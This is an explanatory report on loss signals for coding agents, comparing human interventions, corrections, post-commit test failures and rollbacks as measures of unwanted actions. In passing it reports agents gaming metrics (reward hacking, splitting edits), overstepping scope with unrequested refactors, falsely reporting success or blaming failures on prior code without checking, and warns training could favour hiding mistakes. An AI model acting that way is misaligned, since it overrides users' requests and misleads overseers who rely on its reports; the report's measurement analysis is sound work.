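# Choosing a loss signal for coding agents: human intervention, test failures and rollbacks

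## What a loss signal for a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's files and their recorded history), edits those files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Researchers most often study Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. A person might ask an agent to fix a function that misreads dates on invoices. The agent searches for the function, changes it, runs the project's tests, reads the errors and tries again.

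The model does this work together with a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, permissions and checks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The distinction matters for measurement because the two parts change separately. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools the agent has, what text reaches the model and when the loop stops, while the model stays the same.

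A loss signal is a recorded quantity that a team tries to lower by changing the model or the harness. A team that wants its agent to do fewer unwanted things needs a number that falls when the agent improves. The word "loss" comes from machine learning, where training adjusts a model's weights (its numerical parameters) to lower a computed loss. This report uses the term more broadly, so a count of interruptions on a dashboard becomes a loss signal once somebody rewrites the agent's instructions to reduce it.

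The loss signal stands in for the goal of fewer unwanted actions, which nobody can record directly. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the gap between signal and goal for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores an agent by whether its patch passes the tests that developers wrote for the original fix. Such tests run quickly and need no human reader, but many goals, such as good documentation, are hard to express as a scoring function, and METR concludes that automatic scores may overstate how well agents do real work. Optimising the signal can widen the gap, since an agent may improve its score without doing what the score was meant to measure (reward hacking).

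### The life of a change

While the agent works on the developer's invoice problem, the only signal available is the developer's reaction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In Claude Code sessions, the median turn, meaning the agent's work between one user message and the next, lasted about 20 seconds. Nine turns in ten ended within a minute and a half, though one in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or longer. An interruption happens during a turn, so it usually comes seconds after the action that provoked it. A written correction comes after the turn ends and the user has read the result.

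The agent then reports that it has finished and commits the work, which records it as a step in the repository's history. Automated tests then run on the commit, and may take minutes in a small project and far longer in a large one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) is written for organisations whose test suites are too slow or too partial to run in full on every change. A test failure after the commit contradicts the agent's report that the job was done, whereas a failure before it is an ordinary part of work in progress.

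The next step is a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that Claude Code's pull requests, which were unusually large, waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other four products. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes one repository where a narrow Codex change to the test configuration passed all 14 automated checks and was merged within about a day, while a broad Codex change took two weeks.

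Jarmak's monograph opens with a change that has passed its tests and a reviewer looking at a compact diff (the list of altered lines). The run looks successful, but the record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered.

After the merge, the team deploys the code to users, and missed defects begin to surface. Someone may write a follow-up fix or remove the change in a rollback, called a revert in version control. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that half of the fixes made within 30 days of a merge come in the first week. Kraishan counted reverts over 90 days. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code and reported corrective changes at 10, 30, 90 and 180 days.

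| Signal | Where it appears | Usual delay after the agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | While the agent is working | Seconds |
| Correction in words | After a turn ends | Seconds to minutes |
| Label from a model that reads the session | Any time after the session | Minutes, if the team runs it at once |
| Post-commit test failure | After the agent commits | Minutes to hours |
| Requested change or rejection | Review of the pull request | Hours to days |
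| Follow-up fix | After the merge | Days to weeks |
| Rollback | After merge or deployment | Days to months |
| Code survival | At a stated later date | Weeks to months |

### What counts as an unwanted action

An unwanted action is one the agent took that the people responsible would not have approved if they had understood it in time. We can test this definition on the invoice request.

A coding agent might fix a date function correctly and, in the same patch, refactor three neighbouring files, changing the structure of their code but not its behaviour. The developer wanted ten changed lines, must now review four hundred, and would have refused the extra work if asked. The refactor is an unwanted action, but the code is correct and every test passes, so the tests can't detect the problem. Such cases are common enough to have their own category in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang,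 Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer visibly objected. In 10.2% of the 16,118 episodes it kept, the agent had gone beyond the stated scope. Whether a refactor is unwanted depends on who is responsible for the code, and a maintainer who welcomes tidying would have approved the same patch.

Suppose the repaired function reads 03/04 as the fourth of March for customers who write the day first. No test covers those customers, the reviewer approves the patch, and nobody complains. The approval does not make the action wanted, because the reviewer did not understand what the code would do. Yet every signal in the table may stay at zero. Tang and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases, along with output that a developer silently discards or repairs by hand, because neither leaves a trace in the conversation.

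In a third version, the developer asks for dates in the form 2026-10-07, gets them, looks at the invoice and decides that month names read better. In the log, this correction looks much like the correction of an error. But the agent took no unwanted action, because the developer, fully informed, approved of the format when the agent wrote it. Baumann and colleagues call users who redirect a session's goal midway "mind changers". They found such users in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and in 8.0% of the others. A signal that counts every correction counts these changes of mind against the agent.

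A vague request falls between a change of mind and a mistake. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got an endlessly scrolling list. This is an unwanted action under the definition above because the developer would have stopped it, even though the wording of the request led to it. The definition is based on what people would have approved, regardless of who was at fault.

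### Four uses of a signal

A team can use a signal to train the model's weights, revise the harness's instructions or tools, select among several attempts at one task, or monitor agents already at work.

Training a coding agent requires a numerical score for each of many attempts, without a long wait. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods for updating an agent from its own experience. Of these, 99 use execution outcomes such as tests and builds, and 5 use human judgments, probably because execution outcomes are quicker to collect in large numbers. The choice of score also affects what the model learns. In the survey, Agent-RLVR builds its training signal from unit-test results, while SWE-RL rewards similarity to the patch the project's developers wrote. SWE-RL would therefore give a low score to a correct but unusual repair that would score well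 under Agent-RLVR.

Someone revising an agent's instructions needs to know what went wrong, and a pass rate doesn't show that. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* observes that a score might drop because of overconfidence on an ambiguous prompt, a forgotten test run or an invented command-line option. A few written corrections may be more useful for revising instructions than thousands of pass/fail results. *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (2026) studies one procedure for producing such corrections, in which an agent reviews a completed session and drafts numbered changes to the harness for a human to approve. An approved change may still not help, because it may describe only the task it came from, never reach the model in later sessions, or reach it and have no effect.

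In selection, the team runs the agent several times on the same task and submits the attempt that ranks highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so selection is the least demanding use in that respect. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model that ranks attempts raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0 with one attempt to 68.2 with eight. But the signal has to be available before the team submits an attempt, which rules out reviews and rollbacks.

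A scoring model that is good at selecting the best attempt can still be a poor training signal. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that a scoring model used for reinforcement learning, in which training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, must not only rank the best attempt first but also separate good attempts from bad ones in general. Its scores must also be calibrated, so that attempts scored at 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. For example, if all eight attempts at a task fail, selecting any of them loses nothing, but rewarding the top scorer in training makes the model more likely to repeat a failed attempt.

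A signal used for monitoring can arrive late and be wrong about many single sessions, as long as its errors stay steady from month to month. Tang and colleagues suggest running their log analysis continuously on live sessions for this purpose. In their data, objections per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and false reports of success grew as a share of the remaining objections, a change that a single total would hide. A rollback rate can work well for monitoring even if it is useless for choosing between two patches the same day.

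### Precision, recall, delay, coverage and attribution

Precision is the share of flagged sessions that contain an unwanted action. Recall is the share of sessions with an unwanted action that the signal flags. If 100 of 1,000 sessions contain an unwanted action and a signal flags 80 sessions, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%.

The team sees only the 80 flags, and simple arithmetic ties them to the quantity it cares about:

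flagged rate = rate of unwanted actions × recall ÷ precision

In the example, the flagged rate is 10% × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 8%. If users get busier and read less of what the agent writes, so that recall drops to 30% while precision stays the same, the flagged rate halves to 4% even though the agent has not improved. Baumann and colleagues' figures are ambiguous in the same way. Where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of the lines it produced survived into the commit, compared with 55.9% where human and agent wrote the code together. They caution that the higher figure may reflect better-targeted output or merely less scrutiny.

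Published precision varies widely with how strictly a study defines its signal. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 22.9% of merged agent pull requests had a later fix touching the same file within 30 days, but only 4.5% had one that, on inspection, repaired the agent's change, so the looser definition was right about one time in five. Recall is harder to establish because someone has to find the cases the signal missed. Tang and colleagues report a precision of 0.93 on 200 sampled episodes and an average completeness rating of 1.77 out of 2 on 30 sessions. That rating covers only objections visible in the log, so their recall for unwanted actions as defined here must be lower, by an unknown amount.

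Delay is the time from the action to the signal. Coverage is the share of the agent's work on which the signal could appear. Review comments, for example, can appear only on changes that someone reviews. In Kraishan's data, review records exist for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's, so a low count of complaints about Codex would be weak evidence that its work is good.

A loss signal is attributable if the team can trace it to something the agent did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which defects should not affect. The developers were busier in general, and hardly any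 of the extra fixing could be attributed to the AI's code, though the study calls this result suggestive because it lacked file-level data. Rejections can also mislead. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a pull request by Devin that closed after nine days under Devin's own inactivity rule, with no human comment. Even when the agent did cause the problem, the team still has to find out whether the model or the harness was responsible.

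No signal in the table does well on all five properties, and the choice of signal can reverse a conclusion about which agent is better. Kraishan found that developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days and 14.5% of Devin's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes within 30 days for 5.5% of Codex's and 3.7% of Devin's. Both studies drew on the same public collection of pull requests but filtered it differently, which may account for some of the reversal. A team that wants the fewest reverts would pick Codex, while one that wants the fewest verified fixes would pick Devin. A single objective shared by every team would at least make such comparisons possible and give model developers a fixed target, but it might misjudge the work of teams that want different things. Whether teams should share one objective or each choose their own signal depends on the evidence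 for each candidate.

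## Human interruptions and corrections

Interventions usually come from the developer who asked for the work and is affected by the result. But people step in or hold back for many reasons besides the quality of the agent's work.

### Five kinds of intervention

Suppose the agent repairing the invoice dates tries to run a command that deletes the project's test data. If the harness requires approval, the developer can stop the command before it runs (a refused approval). If it doesn't, the developer may notice the command on the screen and halt the agent mid-turn (an interruption). A developer who sees the damage only afterwards might send a corrective message, such as "put the test data back". Or they might skip the explanation and either restore the files by hand (a manual edit) or close the session and finish the whole job alone (a takeover).

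These five acts leave different traces. The harness can log refused approvals and interruptions as events, so counting them needs no interpretation. Someone has to read a message to tell whether it is a correction. A team can find many manual edits by comparing the lines the agent wrote with the lines the developer committed. A takeover may look exactly like a session that ended well in the log.

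The harness's settings also affect which kind of intervention occurs. Claude Code long asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. In August 2026, its maker, Anthropic, changed the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In those sessions, a classifier model now checks each action, blocking commands it judges dangerous and allowing the rest (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A team that used refused approvals as its loss signal would have seen the number fall sharply that month, even if the agent kept proposing the same commands.

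Refusals also vary with what the agent is asking for. In the same data, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed before starting work. If a team pools permission prompts and plans, its refusal rate will rise whenever the agent writes more plans. A rejected plan is only a proposal, not an unwanted action, and a team may well prefer an agent that proposes a bad plan to one that carries it out.

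### Choosing a denominator

An intervention rate divides a count of interventions by the amount of work in which they could have occurred:

intervention rate = interventions ÷ units of agent work

Interruptions and corrections can be counted per session, turn, action or hour. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt set off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

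A hypothetical team's agent ran 1,000 sessions of that size in March, with 4,000 turns and 40,000 actions in 100 hours of running time. Its developers intervened 200 times. By June, they were writing fuller instructions, and a faster model was doing more with each one. The agent again ran 1,000 sessions, this time with 3,000 turns and 60,000 actions in 80 hours, and the developers intervened 210 times.

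| Denominator | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 0.20 per session | 0.21 per session | up 5% |
| Turns | 5.0 per 100 turns | 7.0 per 100 turns | up 40% |
| Actions | 0.50 per 100 actions | 0.35 per 100 actions | down 30% |
| Hours | 2.0 per hour | 2.6 per hour | up 31% |

The agent in this table looks much better, slightly worse or much worse depending on which rate is used. The rate per action comes closest to measuring how often the agent does something unwanted, because every action is a chance to do so. However, an agent that splits one edit into ten small ones will lower that rate without behaving any better. The rate per session is more useful for estimating how much attention a piece of work needs, provided the pieces stay about the same size. Running time depends heavily on the speed of the model and the developer's machine, so I would trust the hourly rate least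 when the model changes.

A team can also report the share of sessions with at least one intervention. This number climbs with the length of the session. If each turn has an independent probability p of an intervention, a session of n turns has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the share of sessions with at least one intervention is 19% for sessions of four turns and 51% for sessions of fourteen. Real interventions probably cluster, since a session that has gone wrong once is likely to go wrong again, and clustering would lower both figures. Still, this share should rise when a team starts giving its agent longer tasks, even if nothing else changes.

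### Noticing and acting

An intervention on an unwanted action requires three things: the agent must take or propose the action, a person must notice it, and that person must choose to do something about it. People also intervene when the agent has done nothing wrong. The recorded count is therefore

interventions = unwanted actions × share noticed × share acted on + interventions for other reasons

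The two shares multiplied together are the signal's recall. The last term is large and lowers the signal's precision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to group 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5%, the requirements had changed. The published list leaves out smaller groups. The last three groups listed make up about a fifth of all interruptions and need not involve any mistake. Some of the technical context was also presumably missing because the user had not provided it.

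Users may notice only a small share of dangerous actions. In an experiment described in Anthropic's August announcement, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

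Anthropic was arguing for removing these prompts, and its testers were not risking their own projects, so developers at work may look more carefully. But many seem not to look at all. According to the same announcement, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

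These catch rates can be used to illustrate the problem of falling recall with realistic numbers. Suppose an agent sends its users 10,000 permission prompts a month, of which 200 are for unwanted commands. In the first month, users refuse 34 (17%) of the unwanted commands and 26 harmless ones, for a total of 60 refusals. Six months later, the agent hasn't changed, but its users now click "yes" out of habit and refuse only 10 (5%) of the unwanted commands. With the same 26 refusals of harmless commands, the total is 36. The recorded refusal rate has fallen by 40%, even though the number of unwanted commands that went ahead has risen from 166 to 190.

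The agent could even get worse without the team finding out. If it proposed 400 unwanted commands in the later month, twice as many as before, users would refuse 20 of them and 26 other commands. The total of 46 refusals would still be below the original 60.

A team can guard against this by running the experiment on itself. It can occasionally replace the text of a permission prompt with a dangerous command, without running that command, and measure what share its people catch. If they catch 5%, dividing the 10 genuine refusals by 0.05 gives the true figure of 200. The correction only works for commands like the planted ones, and someone has to sort the genuine refusals from the rest. It would be little help in counting unrequested refactors, which an agent can write without special permission.

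Developers also don't always intervene when they notice a problem. A developer who sees the agent add a pointless comment may find it easier to delete it later than to stop the agent, while another developer on the same team may stop it every time.

### Experience and expertise

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved Claude Code's actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

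The first of these measures is a share of sessions and the second a share of turns, so they can't be added or subtracted, but they are consistent with each other. A new user who approves each action has already had a chance to object and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic gives this explanation and two others, that experienced users may bring harder tasks and that the product's default settings steer beginners towards approving each action. The interruption rate could nearly double for any of these reasons without the agent getting worse. Similarly, a team's rate might fall because it hired several beginners, even if the agent hadn't improved.

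Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise from 5% to 9%, which compares beginners with experienced users and counts interruptions per turn. The internal figures follow one company over time and count interventions per session.

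The doubled success rate makes the internal fall in interventions more convincing, because if staff had merely stopped paying attention, more of their hard tasks would probably have ended badly. But the difficulty and success ratings came from Claude itself, the success figure covers only the hardest tasks, and employees of the company that makes the tool are unusual users. I think the two figures are decent evidence that the agent improved, but they don't show by how much.

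The number of actions per prompt also varies with the user's expertise. For the June study, Claude rated each user's apparent expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer asking about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a novice. Each prompt led to about five actions for novices and about twelve for experts. If both groups intervened in 5% of turns, novices would intervene once per 100 actions and experts about 0.4 times, so measuring interventions per action instead of per turn could make the agent look more than twice as bad for novices.

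Novices also got worse results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novice sessions met that standard 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or an annoyed user, experts turned 15% of them into verified successes and novices 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of them, meaning the session failed and produced no code, while every other group abandoned 5% to 7%.

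An intervention count is a poor measure of those abandoned sessions. A novice who gives up after two confusing replies may never interrupt or correct the agent, and so add nothing to the loss, while an expert who rescues the same session with three corrections adds three. We can't tell from the June study how much more often experts correct the agent, because its expertise rating depends partly on whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user.

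### Interventions in successful work

A human intervention does not necessarily mean that a task failed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, looked at successful tasks from the previous six months that would have taken a human an estimated 4–8 hours. More than half involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

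A team that treated every intervention as a failure would therefore have marked most of those successes as failures. Some interventions may well have rescued work that was going wrong. Others may have been a researcher choosing a different experiment after seeing an early result, which is part of research. OpenAI's figure does not separate the two.

The figure also uses the "at least one" measure, which rises with task length. By the formula above, if people intervene in one turn out of twenty, a fourteen-turn task has more than a 50% chance of at least one intervention. Comparing OpenAI's result with a figure for ten-minute tasks therefore doesn't show that the agent misbehaves more often on long tasks, at least without adjusting for the difficulty of the work.

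Questions from the agent complicate the count further. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. When a developer tells the agent which date format to use, the answer redirects the work a little, but the agent's question was not an unwanted action. If a new harness instruction makes the agent ask about date formats before it writes any code, answers will replace some corrections. That may be a real improvement, since the developer avoids reading a wrong patch. A team that logs answers separately from corrections can see this change, and can also see if the agent begins to ask too many questions.

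### From intervention to reward

An intervention marks a place where something may have gone wrong. To learn from it, a team has to decide which of the agent's actions to blame and then change either the model's weights or the harness.

Robotics researchers worked out a simple way to do the former. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, trained robots while a person, or a simulated one, watched and sometimes took control. Earlier methods had the robot copy whatever the person did after taking over, which limits the robot to the person's own skill. RLIF can dispense with copying and uses the decision to intervene as the reward:

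reward = −1 for the step just before an intervention
reward = 0 for every other step

Reinforcement learning then looks for behaviour that incurs as few penalties as possible over time. In the paper's example, a safety driver in a self-driving car slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas one trained to avoid the penalty can learn to stay out of the situation, because the algorithm also attributes the penalty to the earlier steps that led to it. A coding agent would need the same attribution, since a developer may stop a sprawling refactor only at the twentieth file, even though the mistake was opening the second.

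The method rests on an assumption about when people intervene. Let Q(s, a) be the value that the person places on taking action a in situation s. Luo and colleagues model the probability of an intervention as

β, if Q(s, person's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ
1 − β, otherwise

The person compares the agent's action with what they would do. If their own choice is better by more than a margin δ, they intervene with probability β, which the paper sets close to 1, for example at 0.95. Otherwise they intervene only rarely, by mistake. A larger δ describes a more tolerant supervisor. At β = 0.5, an intervention is equally likely in both cases and carries no information, so the paper's theory requires β to be above 0.5.

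Even if a supervisor judges 95% of both good and bad actions correctly, most interventions can be mistaken when bad actions are rare. If 20 of 1,000 actions are bad, the supervisor would stop 19 of them and also 49 of the 980 good ones, so only 28% of the interventions would be correct. A developer reading a single flagged session can't average out such errors, as reinforcement learning can with enough data.

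Luo and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing simulated supervisors who followed the model with others who intervened at random. The timing of the interventions affected scores, though the size of the effect varied by task. On a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, the average score for a robot hand turning a pen was 77.8 with supervisors who followed the model and 35.1 with random ones. The averages were 103.8 and 67.1 for a simulated two-legged walker, and 108.5 and 90.9 for a one-legged hopper.

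The supervisor did not have to be skilled. Hoppers trained under an expert who could reach only about 15% of the reference score reached 108% of it. This is encouraging for software, where many people can recognise a bad patch even if they could not write a good one. When a person supervised a real robot arm, the arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes.

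None of these tests involved a coding agent, and developers fit the assumption poorly. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, far below 95%, while ordinary users refused 3% of all prompts. The comparison is rough because these are different groups of people, but it suggests that a training algorithm would have to learn from the difference between 13.6% and 3%. After 50 prompts, the rates would be 5% and 3%, and refusals may be hardly better than random.

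The rule could easily cover other signs of annoyance besides interruptions, so that the agent would also lose a point for a dissatisfied follow-up message. Training will favour any behaviour that avoids a penalty, which could include hiding a mistake from the person who would have objected.

### From correction to check

A corrective message usually describes what the agent should have done, so a team can use it to improve the harness. Agents often fail to follow the corrections they are shown, which limits the obvious method of saving a correction and showing it to the agent next time.

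Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured this failure using transcripts from one person who had used coding agents daily for about two months. From 32 very long transcripts, they extracted 142 cases in which the user had corrected something the agent did. They turned 19 of these into test tasks and removed the user's preference from the instructions, so that an agent could comply only by luck or by learning from the remaining 123 cases. The tasks included 29 checks on things such as cleaning up files, following a set procedure and keeping to a style. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

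| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules compiled into checks | 70.1% |

Supplying only the relevant rules worked about as well as supplying all of them. The gain came from stating when each rule applies and how to tell whether the agent has followed it, then checking the agent's work against that statement. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then broke it.

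Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce to produce such checks automatically. When a user writes a correction such as "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping.", a model first decides whether the message asks for a lasting change in behaviour. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" does not, so the system discards it once the task is over, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. The system then compares the new rule with existing ones, so that when a user changes their mind, it revises the old rule instead of adding one that contradicts it.

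Next the system tries to write a check. A short program can verify a word limit, but for most rules a language model has to judge the evidence. For the debug files, this evidence is the state of the project's folders at the end of the job. The system then makes up three to nine test cases in which the agent obeys the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule doesn't cover. A second model labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and the system activates the check only if every label and every trial run matches those answers. A clear rule without a reliable check stays in the agent's instructions as advice.

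During later work, the checks can run before an action, after the agent changes a file, and before it delivers its answer. A failed check can block the action or send the work back for revision, up to three times per user message. If evidence is missing, the result is "unknown", which does not count as compliance.

The 70.1% comes from one user's preferences and 29 checks, so another user might get quite different figures. Zhou and colleagues also ran larger tests with simulated users, who corrected the agent during a learning phase and then stopped. On ClawArena, a benchmark of long tasks in which information keeps changing, the best competing memory system left violations in 73.6% of rounds with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, and TellOnce left them in 34.7%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the improvement was smaller, from 88.1% to 68.8%. The checks also use extra computation, and Zhou and colleagues did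 not equalise computation across the systems they compared.

Task scores barely changed. On both benchmarks in the main comparison, TellOnce scored within about 1.6 points of the best competitor and seldom beat it. An agent can therefore respect many more of its user's wishes without completing more tasks, and a team that measured only task success would have missed the improvement. Corrections about the task itself improved results slightly. On SWE-Together, a benchmark of interactive coding sessions, learning from feedback on 60 earlier tasks raised the quality of the first answer from 36.4 to 38.2 for one model and from 37.0 to 38.6 for another.

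Checks are useful as a loss signal because they keep measuring a mistake after users stop looking for it. Once somebody has complained about debug files, for example, the team can record the share of applicable tasks in which the agent leaves them behind. The measured share can still be wrong if the checking model makes mistakes. Checks also cover only mistakes that a person once noticed and objected to, so the team still needs people to look for new ones.

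### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California has dropped its public count of interventions in self-driving cars. Companies testing the cars had to report disengagements, meaning each time the autonomous mode was switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles defends its new regulations, says that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. They mixed precautionary and routine interventions with dangerous failures. A cautious test driver who took over near every school would have made a car look worse than an identical car with a bolder driver. An attentive developer makes a coding agent look worse in the same way.

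The new rules count a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. They also add measures that don't depend on how cautious the supervisor is. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists vehicle immobilisations and hard braking among them, along with the miles travelled, which can be used to calculate rates. The nearest equivalents for a coding agent would be events that the harness can log automatically, such as a run that hangs or a command that the classifier blocks.

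Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 28 April 2026 as the adoption date and lists the rules as in force, with the emergency response provisions taking effect on 1 July. The union group Teamsters California is suing the department over permits for driverless heavy trucks, not over the end of disengagement reports, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

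Under the narrower definition, somebody has to decide whether a takeover followed from a system failure or from a driver's caution, and the company that files the report has an interest in the answer. A software team that drops interventions it considers harmless from its loss signal has the same conflict of interest, especially if the people sorting them also built the agent.

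## Test failures after a commit

An automated test checks the same behaviour in the same way on every commit, whereas people overlook more of an agent's mistakes once they are used to approving its work. The test runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test of the invoice function might supply the text 03/04 and expect 3 April. Developers call a passing test green and a failing one red.

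### When a failure starts to count

A failing test counts against the agent only once the agent has declared the work finished. Earlier failures can be deliberate, since some developers ask the agent to write a test that reproduces the bug, check that it fails, and then change the code until it passes. Penalizing the agent for these failures would reward it for running fewer tests.

The team has to choose the event that marks the end of the work. Agents often commit several times during a task to save their progress, so counting test failures from the first commit would include failures from half-finished code. The agent's final message or the opening of the pull request is a better marker.

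Changes to the harness can affect whether failures appear before or after a commit. If the harness starts requiring the whole test suite to pass before it opens a pull request, the rate of post-commit failures will drop sharply, even if the model's first drafts are as faulty as before. Colleagues still benefit, because less broken code reaches them. But most of the remaining failures will be ones the agent could not have seen on its own copy of the code, such as clashes with other people's work.

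A single missing import can cause hundreds of test failures, so it makes more sense to count finished tasks with at least one failure than to count failed tests.

### Four kinds of test

Existing tests were in the repository before the agent started work. The agent can read and run them, and they check that behaviour that already worked still does. If the invoice totals were right before the agent's commit and a test shows that they are wrong after it, the agent has probably broken something.

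Benchmarks depend on hidden tests, which check the requested behaviour but aren't visible to the agent. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents build software features in stages, uses some tests that fail on the old code and pass on a correct solution, and others that should pass both before and after the change. Few ordinary teams keep hidden tests, but acceptance tests written by a separate group can serve the same purpose.

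The agent also writes its own tests, which can contain the same misunderstanding as its code. If the agent misinterprets 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, it will write a test that expects 4 March, and the test will pass.

After merging changes, teams run regression tests on the shared branch. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) describes test runs before submission, to decide whether a change may go in, and after submission, to decide whether the project is ready for release. The later run can expose faults that no earlier run could. For example, if a colleague renames a date function while the agent is adding a call to the old name, each change may pass the tests on its own even though the merged code fails.

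### From a red test to a charge

Suppose the test for invoice totals fails after the agent has finished. The team needs to establish four things before adding this failure to the agent's loss.

A failed test should first be rerun on the same code, because a flaky test can pass or fail without any change. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined 52,610 builds that developers of open-source Java projects had rerun, and found that 67.7% were flaky. (A build is one automated run of steps such as compiling and testing.) This is not the flake rate for all failures, since developers tend to rerun builds they already suspect. The number of reruns needed is more useful for planning. About 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and a few needed as many as 20.

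If a flaky test fails with probability f on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k reruns passes is

1 − fᵏ

For a test that fails three times in ten, one rerun exposes the flakiness 70% of the time and three reruns expose it 97% of the time. However, reruns can also hide a real fault. If the agent introduces a timing bug that makes the test fail one time in three, two reruns will produce at least one pass 89% of the time, and the team will blame the test. Running the test 20 times on the old code would help, because 20 straight passes would suggest that the agent introduced the flakiness.

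A list of known flaky tests is a poor basis for ignoring failures, because a filter that ignored every failure of those tests would also miss real faults. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), a study of the tests for the Chromium browser, reports that flaky tests are also good at catching such faults.

If the failure persists, the team should run the test on the code from before the agent's change. If the test fails there too, the failure should not count against the agent. Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, studied these inherited failures, along with others that come from outside the current change, such as a misconfigured environment. In a random sample of 383 failed builds from seven Apache projects, developers had explicitly marked 45, or 12%, as unrelated to their change. The median time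 between the failure notice and such a comment ranged from 2.4 to 8.4 hours across the projects. A failure may therefore be attributed to the wrong person for hours, though this elapsed time can include a night's sleep.

Agents often claim that a test failure is unrelated to their change or existed before it, but they seldom check. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents finished 367 stages with a failing test. They made this claim in 321 of them (87.5%), but had run the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. A harness can easily run that check automatically, and should not rely on the agent's claim.

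On a shared branch, dozens of commits may have arrived since the test last passed. The team can search for the responsible commit by bisection, which *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes as repeatedly testing a commit in the middle of the suspect range. If the middle commit passes, the fault came later; otherwise, it came at that commit or earlier. Each test halves the range, so 64 suspect commits take six tests. In a large system, each test may require a full rebuild. *BISCEPTER* reduces this work by starting the search where the fault is more likely to be.

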